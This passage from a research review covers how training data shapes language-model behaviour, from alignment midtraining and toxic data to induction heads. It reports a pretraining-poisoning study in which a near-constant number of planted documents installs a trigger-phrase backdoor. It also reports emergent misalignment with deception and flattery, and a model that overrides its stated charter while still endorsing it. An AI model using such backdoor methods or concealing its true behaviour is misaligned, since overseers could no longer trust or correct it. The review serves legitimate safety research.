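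Later training can also cancel the effect of such documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured price over the charter, the figure fell to 13 percent. The model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

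In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but never involved two of its seven rules. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent, which is still far from reliable. Baines and colleagues used a simple invented setting and mostly one run per condition. They expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones the study copied.

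### Toxic text and hazardous knowledge

The idea that bad examples can help has better support in research on toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They trained each version twice and then tried several ways of making it less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generates text. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

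| Treatment after pretraining | Filtered text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the untreated model more toxic, but it also made every treatment work better. Strong steering raises the loss on ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to include loss as well as toxicity. The model trained on toxic text and steered weakly was less toxic than the filtered model steered strongly, and it also had a lower loss (2.65 compared with 2.88). Above 10 percent toxic text, steering became less effective again. Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things, and that a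 treatment can then suppress it with less damage to the rest of the model.

Coalson and colleagues nearly halved toxicity by filtering the pretraining data with a classifier, which is consistent with these results. They measured toxicity straight after pretraining, and Li's untreated models also became less toxic without the 4chan text. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore choose the corpus that gives the worse assistant.

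Filtering is much more effective at removing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text on hazardous areas of biology. The stricter of their two filters discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the corpus. When the filtered models scored possible answers one at a time, they did no better than guessing on questions about the removed subject. Their scores on general benchmarks did not noticeably fall.

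The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about it. A standard method that suppresses knowledge after training failed quickly, even when the fine-tuning used unrelated Wikipedia text. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information if it was in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a small part of the corpus. A tendency such as rudeness requires no precise information, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. This explanation fits the tracing studies, in which factual answers depended on specific documents, but it is still a hypothesis. Tice's results complicate it because removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices, although adding good examples reduced them much more.

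### Ten experiments in one training run

Most of these studies compare only a few models because pretraining is expensive. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the cost by running ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo 2 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments together changed only 1.8 percent of the text. One experiment added invented facts to the training text, another added benchmark questions, and a third replaced 0.09 percent of the corpus with synthetic mathematics problems. These problems clearly improved the model's reasoning on similar ones, including some that required more steps than any it had trained on.

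Combining experiments is useful only if they don't interfere with each other. If one adds arithmetic problems and another leaks questions from GSM8K, for example, both could raise the GSM8K score, and a single run couldn't separate their effects. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore developed a test for such interactions that trains existing models a little further before the main run. They found negligible interference among their ten experiments, and the test did detect known links between benchmarks. They also reproduced the main results of five earlier studies that had used separate runs.

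Testing several data changes in one training run suits narrow changes, such as adding a set of invented facts. It would probably be harder to use for conduct. Documents about good AI and documents about bad AI both affect how a model behaves as an assistant, so putting them in the same run would mix their effects.

### When the number of documents matters more than their share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, which taught the models to write nonsense whenever a particular phrase appeared. The same number of planted documents had about the same effect at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The team found the same pattern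 in fine-tuning, with a different harmful behaviour.

A likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the association. Further training on clean text did weaken a similar planted behaviour, but slowly. Larger models can also learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the smaller share of planted text.

This differs from learning ordinary facts, where the gap between a fact's appearances can decide whether a model learns it at all. It also differs from Tice's experiment, because a large part of the corpus is relevant to how an AI assistant might behave, and the share of documents could matter more for such a broad tendency. Souly and colleagues studied only behaviours that depend on a particular phrase, and their largest pretrained model was far smaller than current frontier models.

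### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on data with one narrow flaw can make it misbehave in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may begin to give harmful advice about other subjects. The usual explanation is that the data strengthen a general character the model had already learned to imitate, and this character then affects its other answers. This evidence comes from fine-tuning, so it does not show that the same text would have the same effect in pretraining.

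Data can have such effects without looking harmful. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's text that seems unrelated to the trait. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related case, in which GPT-4.1 became misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. When researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on the misaligned model's descriptions of itself, the original GPT-4.1 also became misaligned. The original model's descriptions of itself had no similar effect.

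Both effects make it difficult to screen data by reading it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this difficulty by fine-tuning 17 models on 32 datasets and checking for 16 kinds of misconduct, such as deception and flattery. Frontier models then read part of a dataset and predicted which kinds would increase. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 percent.

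A purpose-built method reached 69.7 percent accuracy. An AI system read the dataset and scored how consistently and how broadly it encouraged misconduct. A simple statistical formula then combined these scores with how common each kind of misconduct was in other experiments and in the model before fine-tuning. A dataset's content therefore helps predict misconduct, but even this method was wrong in about three of ten cases. The method predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, and when Chen and colleagues used its scores to remove suspicious examples from real fine-tuning data, the models usually did better on those questions. The benefit in open conversation was unclear.

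### Why the experiments do not supply a general rule

Tice's experiment is good evidence, at least for multiple-choice questions, that changing about 1 percent of the pretraining text can strongly affect a small model's choices, and that part of the effect can survive post-training. But a useful rule would have to predict how a given text will affect a new model. Documents about bad AI made Tice's finished models worse when the documents appeared late in training and better when they appeared throughout, and such documents made no clear difference to how OpenAI's model behaved as an agent. A rule based only on the documents' content could not predict all three results.

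The effect of a dataset can also depend on what the model was trained on earlier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes four small models that differed only in how much of their artificial pretraining data came from one of two variants. The researchers later fine-tuned all four to misbehave on one task. As that variant's share rose from 32.5 to 100 percent, the spread of misconduct to other tasks, relative to its strength on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Repeating the experiment in natural language would require pretraining many large models on different mixtures, which the researchers consider too expensive.

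## Can training data be linked to the mechanisms inside a model?

Tice and colleagues showed that documents about AI can change a model's choices, but nobody knows which parts of the network those documents changed. A mechanistic account would explain how the text changed those parts and how they affect the model's behaviour, with experiments to confirm each link. Researchers have come closest to this with the induction head, a component that copies text from earlier in the input.

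### How an induction head copies

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Suppose a model has processed "Maria Quell buys pencils. Maria", with each word and the full stop counting as one token:

| Position | Token | Record added by an earlier head |
|---|---|---|
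| 1 | Maria | none |
| 2 | Quell | follows "Maria" |
| 3 | buys | follows "Quell" |
| 4 | pencils | follows "buys" |
| 5 | . | follows "pencils" |
| 6 | Maria | follows "." |

The mechanism needs two attention heads. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it. In a later layer, the induction head at position 6 puts most of its attention weight on the position whose record matches the current token, "Maria". That is position 2, which holds "Quell", so the head makes "Quell" more probable as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred together in training.

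*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early on. During the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text in the input to predict later text. The paper measured this as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means that the model benefits more from extra context. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced this benefit. For large models, the evidence linking the heads to in-context learning was mainly correlational.

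### Text that rewards copying

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of training data lead models to learn from examples in their input. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to label. The test used new characters with random labels, so a model could find the answer only in its input. Models learned to do this only if the training data contained many rare characters and were "bursty", with the same character appearing several times in a sequence. The models that learned from context were poor at remembering labels from training when all characters were equally common, but a single model could do both when some characters were much more common than others, as words are in natural languages.

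Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, carried out a similar search with text. They trained 60 small models on artificial sequences based on the word-pair statistics of web pages, and varied two properties of the sequences. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, like the second "Maria". Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. Heads formed when reliability was above roughly 0.156 × frequency^−0.378, which works out to about 37 percent when one token in ten is a repeat and about 89 percent when one in a hundred is.

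The same team found that the heads form after a number of training tokens proportional to B^0.63 · C^0.38, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence. If the batch size doubles, the heads therefore form after about 55 percent more tokens but about 23 percent fewer training steps. This rule's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The rule may not hold for other kinds of data. Longer sequences reduced the number of steps in these runs, whereas *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a longer context slowed the heads' emergence.

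### Tracing a head to its training text

Influence functions usually estimate how a training document affected a model's output. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied them to single attention heads. They replaced the loss on a query with a measure of how strongly a head promotes the right token when a random sequence repeats, and they restricted the calculation to that head's parameters. A training sample therefore scores high if learning from it would make the head better at copying.

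The team retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored every sample each model saw while its induction heads were forming, about a million samples for the smallest model. They then repeated the training, either ignoring or duplicating roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the samples. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to an equal number of random samples had almost no effect. The experiment gave similar results for previous-token heads.

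Many of the top samples look like junk, including XML files full of encoded data, LaTeX formulas, database rows and a repeated, meaningless string of letters. Quality filters like those for Olmo 3 often remove such text. Repetition alone doesn't explain the scores, because other samples with the same repeated word pairs and triples, and from similar sources, had a smaller effect.

The samples mainly affected when the induction heads formed. All the models eventually reached similar copying scores, and in one test the score still rose when the team ignored 95 percent of the samples during the critical period. The most influential tenth of samples supplied up to half of the total positive influence, and useful samples were spread evenly through training. The training data therefore contains more useful examples than induction heads need, so no single document is necessary. Removing all the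 LaTeX from a corpus would probably only delay their formation.

The team also tested whether the property they had found would work in new text. They gave the top 2,000 samples from the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate text from them. The table shows copying scores at the end of the period when the heads form.

| Parameters | Synthetic samples added | Score without them | Score with them |
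|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns from the 160-million-parameter model raised its own score only to 0.521, so the smallest model's patterns worked better. The added text did not noticeably affect general loss or recall of facts. This is the kind of reusable property that Matlin and colleagues want tracing to find, although these models are tiny. For OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the team traced the heads but did not retrain the models. The top samples for these models contained more abstract repetition, such as tables and phrase templates.

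### Does copying explain in-context learning?

In the Pythia experiments, the in-context learning score rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan regard this as causal evidence for the link that Olsson's team proposed, but concede that something else could have affected both. For example, repetitive text might also train other parts of the network to use context.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link by making copying less useful during training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on 41.7 billion tokens. For one, they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 32 percent of the total. This model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen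 tokens had almost no effect on copying after 5,000 steps.

Both models then attempted 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. The ordinary model scored 20.6 percent and the one with weak copying scored 19.5 percent. When the team excluded the right answer from the examples, the ordinary model scored 15.1 percent and the other scored 22.1 percent. Yet the second model's score on the usual measure of in-context learning got worse as it trained, which suggests that this measure mostly reflects copying. The Pythia results are therefore good evidence that induction heads support copying, but weak evidence that models need them to learn a new task from examples. Şahin's team only weakened copying, so their results don't rule out a smaller role for the heads.

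### Choosing data to build a mechanism

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from a desired change inside a model and calculate the change in data that should produce it. They first measure how each part of a network would respond if a given piece of text counted for slightly more in training. These responses form a matrix χ, so a small change in the data, dh, produces an internal change dμ = χ dh. Inverting the matrix as far as possible gives the required change in the data, dh = χ⁺ dμ. In a model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to the tokens this method selected made the induction mechanism form sooner, while giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

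Wang and Murfet also trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training examples perfectly, so the training loss could not have shown which one a model had learned. One rule requires the brackets to nest properly, while the other requires only as many opening as closing brackets. The string ")(" passes only the second rule. Wang and Murfet changed the proportion of models that learned each rule by varying how many of the training strings were almost nested or almost equal in number.

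A much larger experiment suggests that such choices can have lasting benefits. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the head-based influence scores to choose the first 1.2 billion tokens for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They changed only the order of the text. The model needed 82 billion tokens to match the loss that an ordinary run reached after 100 billion, and its loss was still lower at 100 billion. Text chosen using scores calculated while the mechanism was forming worked better than text chosen using scores calculated afterwards. However, the experiment doesn't establish that better copying caused the lasting gain, because the selected text may have helped in other ways.

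The same team at Tencent found that the most useful text depends on what a model fails to do. They chose 512 facts that the model could recall when asked directly but tended to get wrong in ordinary passages. The model chose the right answer in a new wording 82 percent of the time after further training on unrelated facts, 84 percent after training on plain statements of the 512 facts, and 93 percent after training to use those facts in a passage.

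### When no component is known

For most behaviours, no responsible attention head is known, so in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied refusals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal state into thousands of features, few of them active at once. They selected 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless requests and fitted a simple formula that uses them to predict how likely a 3-billion-parameter Llama model is to begin its reply with "I can't". For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they calculated how one training step would change the formula. An example that taught the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog also affected how the formula treated requests about religious groups and copyright.

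The formula describes the model poorly. On three sets of prompts, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were 64 to 70 percent accurate, while always guessing the more common answer would have been 50 to 68 percent accurate. The team also used the method to flag fine-tuning examples that mainly affected the wrong features. Human reviewers confirmed which ones to remove, and retraining without those raised accuracy from 79.5 to 84.0 percent. The gain was nine answers out of 200 in a single run, and the team did not check whether removing random examples would have helped as much. The experiment also involved only fine-tuning, so it doesn't link refusals to pretraining text.

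### Should AI research focus on training?

Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI has to explain how training produces behaviour. In their view, AI developers leave problems from training to be fixed afterwards, much as film-makers leave problems on set for the editors. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not remove the bias in the model.

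Biderman's team would measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties. Research on induction heads has made progress on all three. Aoyama's rule predicts when the heads form, changes to the data can make them form earlier or later, and the bracket experiment is a small example of designing training.

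One objection is that engineering already works well without such a theory, since trial and error has produced gains. Biderman and colleagues reply that success at one scale provides little evidence about what will work at the next. A second objection is that AI systems could automate the search for better training methods. The researchers answer that this might produce better models whose failures remain just as hard to understand. They partly accept a third objection, that developers often need quick fixes to prevent harm, but want research on training to provide more robust fixes.

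A more practical difficulty is the amount of computation required. Chen, Luo and Pan used about 800 processor-hours for their experiments, and DeepSeek-V4 has 10,000 times as many parameters as the largest model they retrained. Tracing one head in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 took 384 processor-hours, which is feasible, but retraining such a model repeatedly to check the result would take far more. Small models may also be misleadingly simple. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia, the same heads did the copying however the team changed the data, but in the 160-million-parameter model, some heads largely stopped copying and others took over. An account that names a particular head could therefore be wrong for the next training run, even if the general mechanism is the same.

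The shortage of known mechanisms is the hardest objection to answer, because this kind of tracing needs a specific component to study and a test of what it does. One of the few other candidates is an internal structure for syntax, which language models developed suddenly in a study described by Biderman and colleagues. The researchers changed when the structure developed and confirmed that it led to a later jump in grammatical ability. This links the structure to a behaviour, but not to the particular texts that formed it.

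### Proofs and honesty

Induction heads are unusually easy to link to training data. They form within the first few billion tokens, so researchers can repeat that part of training with relatively little compute. Showing a model a random sequence twice tests copying cleanly, and ordinary text contains many examples from which a model can learn to copy.

Proof writing has none of these advantages. Copying probably helps a model keep its symbols consistent from line to line, but choosing a useful intermediate result must depend on other mechanisms, which nobody has mapped. Strong proof writing also appears only in large models and depends heavily on reinforcement learning, so researchers would have to trace it through several stages of training. They might be able to study parts of the skill the way they studied induction heads, if they can isolate each part and write a test for it. But the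 work on induction heads gives little reason to expect that the same texts would matter for proof writing.

Honesty raises a different problem, similar to the one in the bracket experiment. A model that gives the answer best supported by its information will behave the same as one that gives the answer its graders prefer, wherever the graders are right. To favour the first mechanism, the training data would need cases where the graders are wrong and the developer knows it. Asking the model about its principles would not be an adequate test either, as Baines and colleagues' experiment with the trading charter showed.
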